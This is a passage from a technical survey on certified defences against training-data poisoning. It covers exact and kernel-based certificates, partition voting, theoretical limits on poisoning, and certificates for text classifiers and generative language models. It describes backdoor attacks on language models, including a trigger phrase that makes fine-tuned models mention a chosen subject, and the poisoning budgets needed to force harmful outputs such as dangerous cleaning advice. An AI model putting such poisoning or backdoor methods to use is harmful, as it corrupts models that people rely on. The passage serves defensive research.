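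Even these intervals leave a small gap between the certified predictions and the truly robust ones, because the box they form contains combinations of parameters that no single flip produces, such as the highest value of one parameter together with the highest value of another. To close the gap, the calculation has to derive the test predictions directly from the poisoned data, without using the box.

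### One program for data, training and testing

Sosnin and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper with a mixed-integer program, which is an integer program that also has ordinary numerical variables. Their program has three parts:

1. **The data.** Each training example has a switch s that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise. If each feature can move by at most ε, the altered value x̃ must satisfy x − εs ≤ x̃ ≤ x + εs. With s = 0, this forces x̃ to equal x. The switches can add up to at most n.
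2. **The training run.** The program contains a separate copy of the parameters for every step. Equations describe the network's outputs, the gradients and the update that leads to the next copy. A neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs needs a yes-or-no variable to record whether it is active.
3. **The test.** Each test input has a yes-or-no variable for its predicted class. The program maximises the number of wrong predictions, or some other goal of the attacker.

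The weights depend on the poisoned data, so each product of a weight and an input multiplies two unknowns. This makes the problem quadratic and much harder than checking a network whose weights are already fixed. The program must also represent the loss function exactly, which is possible for the hinge loss and the squared error but not for the usual multi-class classification loss.

While it runs, the solver keeps the most damaging attack it has found and an upper bound on the damage from any attack. If that attack's damage equals the upper bound, the attack is the worst possible one and the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

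The proof covers one training run with a fixed initialisation and data order. It would not apply to a run with a different random seed, even on the same data.

The experiments are very small. Every model is a single linear layer, and the solver had one hour and eight processor threads for each problem:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers, two species) | 80 | 4 | 20 |
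| Halfmoons (two crescents) | 100 | 9, computed from 2 coordinates | 40 |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | 89 |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved the worst case for up to five flipped labels out of 100, which covers about 79 million possible combinations. With six or more flips, it ran out of time and returned an upper bound.

On the Diabetes dataset, the attacker could change up to 50 labels by at most 0.5 each and tried to maximise the total loss during training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate, so the model never converged. Solving the exact program finds this strategy automatically, but an analyst who tested only standard attacks might have missed it.

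Two improvements make the solver faster. The first helps with the upper bound, for which the solver needs good initial limits on every quantity in the program. Sosnin and colleagues get these from interval methods, then tighten the limits on the test scores. To do this, they solve two extra problems for a single imaginary input that can stand in for any test input, rather than two for each test input. The second improvement is a separate search for better attacks, which swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retrains the model and keeps any improvement. On Iris, with eight arbitrarily replaced examples, the tighter limits improved the upper bound faster but hardly helped to find attacks. Adding the search substantially reduced the time needed for a proof.

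On all these datasets, earlier interval and relaxation methods certified 0% accuracy. With so few examples, each poisoned one contributes a large share of the average gradient. Exact methods are therefore most useful on small problems where interval methods fail, but they quickly require too much computation on larger ones.

### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Training is much simpler to describe if a network's hidden layers are wide enough. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are by comparing how the network's outputs on them respond to small changes in its parameters. It is the inner product of the gradients of those outputs with respect to the parameters, averaged over random initialisations. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large output weights makes the same predictions as an SVM that uses this kernel.

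The SVM's score for a test input x is a weighted vote of the training examples:

score = α₁y₁Q₁ + α₂y₂Q₂ + … + αₙyₙQₙ,

where Qᵢ is the similarity between x and training example i, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, each between 0 and a constant C. This is a convex problem, and a known set of conditions characterises its solution exactly. A certificate can include these conditions directly, without following the individual updates.

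Gosch and colleagues used this approach to certify graph neural networks against an attacker who slightly alters the features of some nodes. The attack changes the similarities, so they calculate an interval for each one and use a mixed-integer program to find the worst values. The intervals allow combinations that no attack could produce, so the certificate is incomplete. It covers backdoors if the attacker can also alter the test node. The program grows with the number of labelled nodes, so it suits graphs with few labelled nodes.

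Flipping labels does not change the similarities, so these intervals are unnecessary. Sabanayagam and colleagues' LabelCert, which produced the exact collective certificates for the karate club network, therefore gives exact answers for infinitely wide networks. But its program is NP-hard to solve, and the method is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

### Choosing the label flips greedily

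The difficulty in LabelCert comes from the weights. A flipped label changes the sign of one term in the score, but it can also change every αᵢ, because the SVM has to train again. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this in a method called ScaLabelCert, which makes C so small that the weights never change. For each training example, add up the absolute values of its similarities to all the training examples, including itself. If the largest of these sums is S, the condition is

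C × S ≤ 1.

During training, raising a weight αᵢ changes the SVM's objective at a rate of at most C × S − 1. If C × S is at most 1, this rate is never positive, so minimising the objective sets every weight to its maximum, C, whatever the labels are. A small C means strong regularisation, because it limits the influence of each example. If 50,000 training examples all had a similarity of 1 to each other, C could be at most 0.00002 to meet the condition.

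With equal weights, only the similarities and labels matter. Suppose the model predicts +1 for x, and five training examples contribute

+3, +3, +2, +1 and −2

to the score, which is 7. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. If the attacker flips one of the threes, the score falls by 6 to 1 and the prediction stays the same. Flipping both reduces it to −5 and changes the prediction. The certified radius is therefore one.

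The attacker should flip the labels with the largest contributions, since no other choice of the same number of labels reduces the score by more. The certificate is therefore exact, and the defender only has to sort the contributions and count how many flips it takes to change the prediction. With more than two classes, the defender does a similar calculation for each rival of the winning class and takes the smallest count.

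For networks trained with a squared-error loss, the equivalent kernel method is kernel regression. Its score is also a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, as in the least-squares model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The greedy certificate is therefore exact for any value of the regularisation parameter λ. However, the calculation requires the similarity between every pair of training examples, which for CIFAR-10 would be 2.5 billion numbers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ran regression on a full training set only for MNIST-1-7.

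With the SVM, they could certify a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Some of its predictions were certified against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 models cannot certify against more than 500. Both methods used SimCLR features. In a comparison using these features and similar but not identical models, ScaLabelCert's certified accuracy was well above that of Abstract Gradient Training at every clipping level tested.

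The CIFAR-10 network had one hidden layer and no activation function, so despite its infinite width it could only compute linear functions of the features. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times

ln(w) / √w

with high probability. This ratio is 0.22 for 1,000 neurons and 0.014 for a million. If an attack leaves the SVM's score barely above zero, the real network could still change its prediction. The certificate is therefore exact only in the limit.

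### White-box certificates inside a vote

Partition voting assumes that one flipped label gives the attacker full control of a base model, which is usually far too pessimistic for models trained on thousands of labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' EnsembleCert replaces this assumption with the number of flips needed to change each vote.

Suppose seven base models classify an email and vote five to two for "spam". Under the standard certificate, two flipped labels could reverse the result, so the radius is one. Now suppose a white-box certificate shows that changing each of the five "spam" votes requires at least 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 flips, respectively. The attacker has to change two of them, and the two easiest to change require at least 4 + 6 = 10 flips, so the radius is nine.

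With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival reduces the lead by two. Moving it to a third class reduces the lead by only one, but may need fewer flips. The attacker can also move a vote from a third class to the rival. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best set of items to fit in a bag. Solving it can take exponential time in general, but here the lead never exceeds the number of models, so the time grows only with the square of that number. On CIFAR-10, certifying one input took about five seconds with 50 partitions and just under two minutes with 500.

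Mohgaonkar and colleagues used EnsembleCert to test how the number of partitions affects robustness. The table gives the median radius, in label flips, over correctly classified test inputs for kernel regression with strong regularisation.

| Dataset | λ | Few partitions | Many partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 219 flips (10 partitions) | 173 flips (1,000 partitions) |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 356 flips (12 partitions) | 82 flips (1,200 partitions) |

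With ten partitions, the standard certificate could cover at most five flips on CIFAR-10, no matter how robust each base model was. These results show that the limit comes from the proof, not the ensemble. As the number of partitions grows, a single flip is more likely to change a base model's vote, and the white-box certificate approaches the standard one.

The advantage of few partitions depends on strong regularisation. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flips can easily change even a base model with plenty of data, and the median radius grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With the SVM, the number of partitions made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the median fell sharply when the number first increased.

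Levine and Feizi did better than 219 flips on CIFAR-10. They certified a median of 392 with 1,000 partitions and different base models, even though their median counts misclassified inputs as having no certificate. Heavy partitioning can therefore give larger certificates when the base models suit it. But if a base model is already robust, splitting the data can lose much of that robustness. On MNIST-1-7, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the budget where the best ensemble of such models reached zero.

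EnsembleCert can also use base models of ordinary width if another method certifies them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with linear networks and Abstract Gradient Training, increasing the number of flips until the certificate for each base model failed. Even these looser certificates improved substantially on the standard vote. However, repeating the calculation for each number of flips was so slow that they tested only small numbers of partitions.

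## Limits on what any defence can guarantee

A better proof can enlarge an ensemble's certificates without retraining, so a small certified radius may reflect the method more than the task. But some limits apply to every method, because with enough poisoning the training data fits a false labelling as well as the true one.

### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi propose that the more data a task takes to learn, the less poisoning any defence can tolerate for a training set of a given size. Suppose even the best learner needs at least n clean examples to predict a given input correctly with some fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n insertions and deletions.

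For example, with N = 50,000 and n = 500,

N/n = 50,000/500 = 100.

Suppose a learner needs 500 clean examples and an attacker poisons 100 of its 50,000 training examples. A random sample of 500 then contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't rely on drawing a clean sample. This is only an intuition, since one poisoned example in 500 may do no harm.

In the formal version, the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and aims to make the prediction no better than a random guess. The conjecture is that this takes at most a constant times N/n changes on average, for any learner it covers. The constant is unspecified, so the limit in the example could be 50 or 300. The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore their data, because no attack can change their predictions. It therefore covers only learners that follow the labels, meaning that swapping "cat" and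 "dog" throughout the training set must also swap them in the predictions.

The value of n can vary between inputs. Handwritten 1s are easier to learn than 8s, so they should tolerate more poison. Suya and colleagues point out that the conjecture may overstate the threat to overall accuracy, because attacks on different inputs may require different poison.

### Partition voting and data efficiency

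To use partition voting in the example, the defender can train 100 base models on 500 examples each. If 75 of them vote for the correct class and 15 for its strongest rival, the lead is 60 and the certified radius is about 30. In general, if the lead is a share g of all the votes, the radius is about

g × N/(2n).

This is a constant multiple of N/n, so if the conjecture is true, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor. Wang and Feizi note that this optimality holds only with the most data-efficient base learner.

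If a new learner did equally well with 250 examples, the defender could train 200 base models, which would double the radius to about 60. On GTSRB, for instance, distorted copies of the images tripled the certified robustness, and the base models needed only a quarter to a third as much data for the same accuracy.

The conjecture also implies that a defence much stronger than partition voting must contain a more data-efficient learner. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers were certified against much more poison than partition voting when the required accuracy was low. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* attributes this advantage to comparing images by features that describe the directions of edges. Partition voting became about as robust once its base models compared images in the same way and abstained when no training image was close enough.

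### Where the conjecture holds and where it fails

The conjecture is easiest to prove for pure memorisation. Suppose there are m equally common inputs with unrelated labels. A learner has to see an input to know its label, which takes about m examples. A training set of N examples contains about N/m copies of each input, and if an attacker replaces every copy of one input, the learner can only guess its label.

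A second proof covers tasks where the learner can already sort the examples into k groups and only has to match each group with its label. The matching takes about k examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats any learner. Levine and Feizi's experiment with ones and sevens was close to this case with k = 2, which helps explain how their certificates could cover 45.8% of the labels.

A more general argument compares two possible distributions of the data, U and V, that call for different labels for the test input. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Two bounds follow:

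- To tell U from V reliably, a learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples.
- An attacker can make N examples from U look exactly like examples from V with an average of δN changes.

If about 1/δ examples are also enough to learn the task, then n is about 1/δ and the attack takes about N/n changes, which matches the conjecture.

With noisy labels, however, learning can take far more than 1/δ examples, and the conjecture then fails. Suppose every training example is the same email, and each label is "spam" with probability 51%. Identifying the more common label with 90% confidence takes about 4,100 examples, so with N = 50,000, N/n is about 12. But counting all 50,000 labels typically gives "spam" a lead of about 1,000, which takes about 1,000 insertions or deletions to overturn. The gap widens as the probability approaches 50%, so no single constant works for every task. Partition voting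 is also far from optimal here, since 12 partitions of about 4,100 examples can certify at most six changes.

The paper's results for Gaussian classes leave the same gap. They show that with k classes, learning takes at least about k/Δ examples and poisoning a share of about Δ/k of them defeats any learner, where Δ measures how much closer the input is to its own class centre than to the next. These bounds confirm the conjecture only if k/Δ examples are also enough to learn, which the results do not establish.

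### How many inputs can an attacker reach?

Learning theorists have proved limits on the share of test inputs that are vulnerable to a targeted attack. In this attack, the attacker sees the test input and then replaces a share η of the training examples. The basic results assume that some rule in a known class, such as linear classifiers, labels every clean example correctly.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that if the attacker's budget b grows more slowly than the number of training examples N, any class that is learnable from clean data is also learnable under attack, with certificates for nearly all inputs. The learner is a partition vote with about √(bN) partitions of √(N/b) examples each. With a million examples and a budget of 100, this gives 10,000 partitions of 100 examples, and the attacker can reach at most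 1% of the models. As N/b grows, the partitions get larger and the attacker's share of the models shrinks, so the error under attack approaches zero.

The result is very different if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues construct a distribution on two parallel circles, one above the other. All points on the upper circle are labelled "spam" and all points on the lower one "legitimate", so a horizontal plane halfway between the circles separates the classes perfectly.

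To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle, across the common centre. A tilted plane through that centre now fits all the labels. Clean data labelled by this plane would look exactly the same, so any learner that would eventually learn the plane from clean data also learns it here and misclassifies the target. The attacker can do this to any point on either circle, so the error under attack approaches 100%.

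A learner can avoid this result by accepting a small permanent error. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses about 7ηN partitions, each with 1/(7η) examples. Partition size doesn't grow with the dataset, so most partitions contain too few points from the short arc to mislead the classifiers trained on them. However, the vote would also overlook such an arc if its labels were real.

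Their bound depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For planes through a fixed centre in three dimensions, d is 3. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker replaces ηN examples, so they reach at most 1/7 of the models. To win the vote on an input, at least 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 of the models must already be wrong about it.
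2. A good learner with s clean examples has an average error of at most about d/s, which here is 7dη.
3. If the average error is 7dη, at least 5/14 of the models can be wrong on at most 14/5 × 7dη, or about 20dη, of the inputs.

With d = 3 and 0.1% poison, the error under attack is therefore at most about 6%.

Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, in general, no learner can guarantee an average error below a constant times dη. Suppose that d rare inputs have unrelated labels and each makes up slightly less than a share η of the data. The attacker can then replace every copy of the target, so the learner has to guess its label. The rare inputs make up about dη of the data, so the average error is about dη/2.

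As in the lethal dose conjecture, the largest tolerable share of poison is about one divided by the number of clean examples needed. Reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε clean examples, and this error is still achievable with a poison share of up to about ε/d. Unlike the conjecture, this result is a theorem, but it assumes that a perfect rule exists and describes the worst distribution for each class.

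### When no rule is perfect

Targeted attacks do much more damage when labels are noisy, as real labels usually are. Hanneke and colleagues reduce the problem to predicting a coin toss from earlier tosses. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often in 10,000 tosses. The number of heads is nearly always within 150 of 5,000. An attacker who knows the next toss can therefore change about 150 earlier ones, or 1.5%, and almost always make the learner predict the wrong side, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time.

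For every deterministic learner, there is some coin for which an attacker can provably force the learner's error to at least about twice that of the best fixed rule, using a share of poison that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. There is also a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times that of the best rule, plus a constant times dη.

A learner can avoid the multiplication by using randomness. In the coin example, it can pick 67 tosses at random and predict the majority among them. The attacker has altered only about one of the 67, which rarely changes the result, so the error rises from 50% to about 60% instead of nearly 100%. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that a randomised learner can keep the extra error to about √(dη), and that no learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For larger classes, their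 learner uses a technique from differential privacy: it picks a rule at random, strongly favouring rules with few mistakes.

The guarantee can hold even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance. Suppose the learner draws a number u between 0 and 1, then computes the probability that a sample of 67 tosses would contain more heads than tails. It predicts heads if u is below that probability. The attacker can only move this probability within a range of about 40% to 60%, so knowing u doesn't help if u is 0.2 or 0.9.

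These are results about rates, and the constants are too large for practical use. The upper bound that Chornomaz and colleagues prove is

36 × √(dη) × ln(e/(dη)),

which exceeds 100% unless dη is below about four in a million. Collecting more data does not remove the problem either. For any learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an extra error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

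### Guaranteeing the correct label

A low error under attack still leaves the user unsure which predictions are right. The *robustly reliable* learner of Balcan and colleagues returns each label with a number η, the largest share of corrupted training data for which it can guarantee that the label is correct. This guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class.

Their main theorem identifies exactly which inputs can keep such a guarantee under every attack of size η. They are the inputs on which the true rule agrees with every rule in the class that differs from it on at most 2η of the clean training examples. The learner described earlier, which compares all rules with few mistakes, protects all of them.

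No other learner can protect more. Suppose a rule h disagrees with the true rule on the test input and on 2% of the training examples. The attacker relabels half of that 2% to match h. The received labels now differ from the true rule on 1% of the training examples and from h on another 1%. Either rule could be the true one, so a learner that guaranteed its label for the test input against 1% corruption would be wrong in one case.

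The share of inputs this protects depends on the distribution. If inputs are spread uniformly over a nine-dimensional ball and the classifiers are linear, with boundaries through its centre, a learner with enough data can guarantee over 80% of its predictions when 1% of the data is poisoned. On the two circles, it can't guarantee any, because for every point some tilted plane fits nearly all the data but mislabels that point.

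Yet a partition vote on the same circles can be correct on most points and certify that those predictions are stable. A stability certificate compares two runs of a known algorithm, so it needs no assumption about the true labels. The vote is correct because the true plane happens to be horizontal, but the data alone cannot establish this, so a guarantee of correctness has to assume that the true plane is not tilted.

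Flexible models such as large neural networks require a still stronger assumption. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2024) observe that the learner must abstain on an input if two rules in the class fit the training data perfectly but disagree on that input. A class that can fit any labels contains such a pair for every new input, so they also assume a limit on the complexity of the true rule.

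For example, suppose a spam filter is trained on 20 emails, each with a different number of links, from one to 20. Emails with up to ten links are labelled "legitimate" and the rest "spam". The complexity of a rule is the number of times its label changes as the number of links increases. The simplest rule that fits all 20 emails has one change. A new email falls between the ones with five and six links. To label it "spam", a rule must either change at least three times or mislabel at least five of the 20 emails. If the attacker inserted at most four emails and the true rule changes at most twice, "legitimate" is guaranteed to be correct.

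The user must decide what complexity is plausible, and the learner reports how much complexity the guarantee allows. Calculating this limit generally requires solving a new training problem for every test input. Blum and Saless avoid this in some cases, including rules on a line like the one above, by reusing earlier calculations. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends reliable prediction to test inputs from a different distribution than the training data, but still assumes the true rule belongs to the known class.

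## Certificates for language models

A language model that sorts texts into a few classes is a classifier, so the certificates for image classifiers carry over to it with small changes. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adapts partition voting to backdoors whose trigger is a few words. It hashes each distinct word, rather than each training example, into one of m groups, and each base model trains and predicts using only the words in its own group. If an attacker plants the word "actually" in thousands of film reviews, every copy falls into the same group and can affect only one vote. With seven groups and a vote of six to one, the prediction withstands any trigger of up to two words, however many reviews contain it.

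Some triggers are sentence structures, such as a particular kind of opening clause, so Pei and colleagues also sort the words in each group into a fixed order. The base models receive scrambled fragments, and they become less accurate as the number of groups grows. The experiments used three, five and seven groups, so the certificates cover at most three trigger words. Like those of Weber and colleagues, the certificates rule out any effect from the trigger, but not from false labels that the attacker adds with it. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) instead uses randomized smoothing to certify text classifiers against backdoors.

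### Why a guarantee for a label does not cover a sentence

Models that write text are harder to certify. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and each choice depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Choosing a response of 100 tokens is like choosing among about 10⁴⁷⁰ classes. Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker address this problem in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

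Certifying each token as if it were a label does not work. Partition voting might prove that ten changes to the training data would not change the fifth token, but the proof assumes that the first four tokens stay the same. If the attacker can change the second token, the base models receive a different text when they vote on the fifth, and the proof no longer applies.

A guarantee that nothing changes may also be more than the user needs. Ghitu and Wicker compare two answers to a question about cleaning. One begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The other begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. The change from "You" to "To" is harmless in itself. In a laboratory procedure, on the other hand, a change from 2.3 to 2.2 grams could matter a great deal. They therefore define two properties:

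- **Stability** at budget r means that no training set within r changes alters any token of the response.
- **Validity** at budget r means that no training set within r changes makes the model produce a given harmful output.

A stable response is also valid, provided that it wasn't harmful to begin with. A valid response need not be stable.

### Moving votes to the harmful token

Ghitu and Wicker divide the fine-tuning data into shards and fine-tune a copy of the same pretrained model on each one. The copies then vote on every token. For stability, they compute the radius of a single token with the usual partition-voting formula. For validity, they introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which finds the smallest amount of poisoning that could make one particular token win the vote.

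For example, suppose that 20 base models vote on the next token after "mix bleach with". "Water" gets nine votes, "cold" six, "plain" three and "ammonia" two. Two changes are enough for "cold" to overtake "water", so the stability radius is one, but that attack achieves nothing harmful. An attacker who wants "ammonia" has to take votes from whichever other token is ahead at the time:

| Changes | "water" | "cold" | "plain" | "ammonia" |
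|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

If ties go against "ammonia", it wins only after the fifth change, so the validity radius is four. After the fourth change, it is ahead of "water" but still tied with "cold". A proof that compared "ammonia" only with the leading token would have certified only three changes.

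The same answer follows from a short calculation. After m changes, the target has v + m votes, where v is the number it started with. Every rival must then have at most v + m − 1, and the attacker can remove only m votes from them. The attack therefore needs the smallest m for which

sum over rivals c of max(0, v_c − (v + m − 1)) ≤ m.

With four changes, the rivals must drop to five votes each, which requires removing 4 + 1 = 5 votes. With five changes, they only need to drop to six, which requires removing three.

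The formula that Ghitu and Wicker print differs from this by starting from the target's existing votes instead of from zero, so it returns a positive value even when every base model already picks the harmful token. A sound certificate has to count only the votes that change. The discrepancy disappears for targets that start with no votes.

### From one token to a whole response

The guarantee for a longer response depends on the first token that changes. Suppose the first three tokens have stability radii of 12, 3 and 15, each computed with the preceding tokens unchanged. If an attack changes the response, all the tokens before the first changed one are the same, so every base model trained on an unaltered shard receives the same text as before and casts the same vote. The radius of the first changed token therefore applies. The radius for the whole sequence is the minimum, three, so an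 attack needs at least four changes to alter it. The third token's radius of 15 no longer applies once an earlier token has changed, because it was computed for the original text.

Ghitu and Wicker also take the minimum over positions for validity. This gives a sound but often very loose bound on the number of changes needed to produce a whole harmful phrase. Suppose the tokenizer splits "ammonia" into "amm" and "onia", and forcing "amm" takes five changes. Once "amm" is in the text, a clean model will almost certainly continue with "onia", so the attacker needs no changes for that token. The minimum is then zero, which gives no guarantee. But the attacker needs both tokens, so the right bound is the maximum over positions, which here is at least five changes.

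Even the maximum can understate the difficulty, because the attacker has to choose one set of shards to poison for all the tokens, and the best shards for forcing one token may not be the best for the next.

The minimum shows whether an attacker could take over at any point in a harmful answer that the model had already begun, for example because a user typed the beginning. The maximum assumes that the attacker must produce the exact phrase from its first token, directly after the prompt. It does not cover the same phrase after a different opening sentence, or the same advice in other words. A defender who certifies that the model cannot write "mix bleach with ammonia" still needs another certificate for "combine ammonia and bleach".

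Voting on each token is slow, because all the base models must finish one token before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker also have each model write a phrase of several tokens on its own, then take a vote on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, checking validity took about a fifth of the computation, and the guarantees were similar. Longer phrases save more time but split the vote, since models that agree on the content may still choose slightly different words.

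Later phrases in the response were often more robust than earlier ones. The models tended to end with standard refusals, on which nearly all of them agreed, so some of the certified text was stable because it had little content.

### Certified tool calls

The largest experiment concerns agents that call external tools, for instance to make a payment. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 training examples that use 150 tools and divided them into 500 shards of 100. On each shard, they fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They compared adapting every layer with adapting only the last three:

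| | Correct tool | Median changes needed for an attack | Time per response on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| Every layer | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| Last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

The median radius of 249 is close to the limit of 250 for 500 models and amounts to 0.5% of the training data. The radius is the number of changes an attack needs, so the median prediction is provably safe against 248 changes. Running all 500 models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would need 500 times the hardware. Training was much less demanding, and the whole system took less than two hours to train and deploy on a single GPU.

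In the experiment, every other valid tool call counted as harmful. The target that needs the fewest changes is then the runner-up, and making it win takes as many changes as in ordinary partition voting. The experiment therefore shows that voting works at this scale, but it hardly tests the advantage of TPA, which is largest when the harmful output has little support.

A median of 249 means that nearly all 500 models agree on the typical call, although each has seen only 100 examples. Much of that agreement probably comes from the pretrained model they share. The models can agree on the wrong tool. Since 67% of the calls are correct and half need at least 249 changes, at least 17% must meet both conditions. The true share is likely to be higher, because unanimous answers tend to be right more often.

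Hashing each example separately would rarely produce shards of exactly 100 examples. If the split depends on the order of the data, the guarantee covers only attacks that alter examples in place.

### Certified preference training

Developers also fine-tune language models on human preferences, using pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. Ghitu and Wicker used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They divided Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses into 20 shards, so no certificate could cover more than about ten changes.

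The table shows how many test prompts have a certified first token. The first token matters especially because many attacks on safety training work by replacing an opening such as "Sorry" with "Sure".

| Model | Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability, plain vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
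| Gemma2-2B | Stability, plain vote | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, plain vote | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

Validity is much easier to certify than stability at five changes, but only slightly easier at nine. If the harmful token starts with no votes, five changes give it at most five, so it cannot beat a token that started with ten of the 20 votes. With nine changes, the other token must start with 18.

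A run-off between the two leading tokens raised stability by up to 46 percentage points. Rezaei and colleagues gained less than five points when they added a run-off to the same kind of ensemble for images. The gain may be larger here because there are so many tokens that the base models split their first-round votes among several similar openings, and the run-off recombines those votes. At nine changes, the run-off certifies more first tokens as stable than TPA certifies as valid. A stable harmless opening cannot turn into a harmful one, so for large budgets the better voting rule helped more than the narrower guarantee. The comparison is not exact, because the stability tests sampled tokens slightly more randomly.

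Few tokens after the first can be certified. Against a single change, the certified part of a response averaged about six tokens with a plain vote and eight with a run-off. Against nine changes, it averaged at most half a token with a plain vote and about one with a run-off. For agents that act over many steps, Liu and colleagues also certify the total reward, which can stay high even if some individual actions change. Certifying a similar score for a whole response might suit long texts better than guaranteeing every token.

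For validity, Ghitu and Wicker used the dataset's helpful but unsafe responses as the targets. They report an average horizon of 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes. They define the horizon as the last position at which the attacker cannot force the next harmful token, given all the harmful tokens before it, so some earlier positions may be unsafe. An unbroken run of 20 safe positions would be surprising, since a clean model can easily predict many of the words in any fluent sentence. If the experiments used the TPA formula as printed, these figures are also too high wherever base models already favour the harmful token.

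Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is much more robust than DPO. But their experiments cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because the tool-calling test also used a different dataset and 25 times as many shards.

Other theoretical work on preference data covers narrower cases. Bose and colleagues' certificate against adaptive attackers applies only to a linear reward model. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies how an attacker could create preference pairs that force a model to adopt a chosen behaviour, and compares DPO with methods that learn a reward model first.

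### Several prompts at once

Ghitu and Wicker count an attack on a conversation as successful only if the model repeats the harmful advice at every turn, such as when a user who has been given dangerous cleaning advice asks, "Are you sure?" The attacker then has to find one set of shards that works for every turn, which may take more changes than any single turn would. But a user who acts on the first answer can be harmed even if the model would have corrected itself later.

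The multi-turn certificate extends the collective certificate of Chen and colleagues to targeted attacks. In experiments on batches of 100 prompts, it raised the share of valid first tokens against nine changes from 54.8% to 99.0% for OLMo, from 26.2% to 95.5% for Gemma and from 38.6% to 92.6% for Qwen. These figures bound how many prompts in a batch one poisoned dataset can affect. For Gemma, an attacker could choose which prompts to target, but could force the harmful opening on no more than about five in 100.

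The optimisation problem behind these figures can also miss successful attacks. An attacker scores two points for each poisoned shard that had voted for one of the leading tokens and one point for any other, and an attack counts as successful only if its points reach a threshold. Suppose two tokens have six votes each and the other eight votes go to eight different tokens, none of them the target. The threshold is then above seven. An attacker who poisons seven of the shards that cast those eight votes scores only seven points, but the target now has seven votes and beats both leading tokens. The true guarantees may therefore be weaker than the reported ones.

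### A test with 10% poisoned preferences

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a backdoor attack against their ensembles. They altered about 10% of the preferred responses to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured the attack's success by how much more often the model mentioned the subject after this trigger than a model trained on clean data did.

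Attacks succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two sampling temperatures. The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, with OLMo as the model and Tesla as the subject. The ensemble reduced it to 5.7%, which was also the highest rate against any ensemble.

The certificates cannot explain this result, because they cover at most nine or ten changes, whereas poison spread through 10% of the data would reach every shard. One possible explanation is that 20 separately trained models rarely produce the unwanted subject at the same point in a response, so it loses the vote. Another is that each base model trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and may not have learned the backdoor as thoroughly. Testing a base model on its own would help distinguish between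 the two explanations.

### The pretrained model and its data

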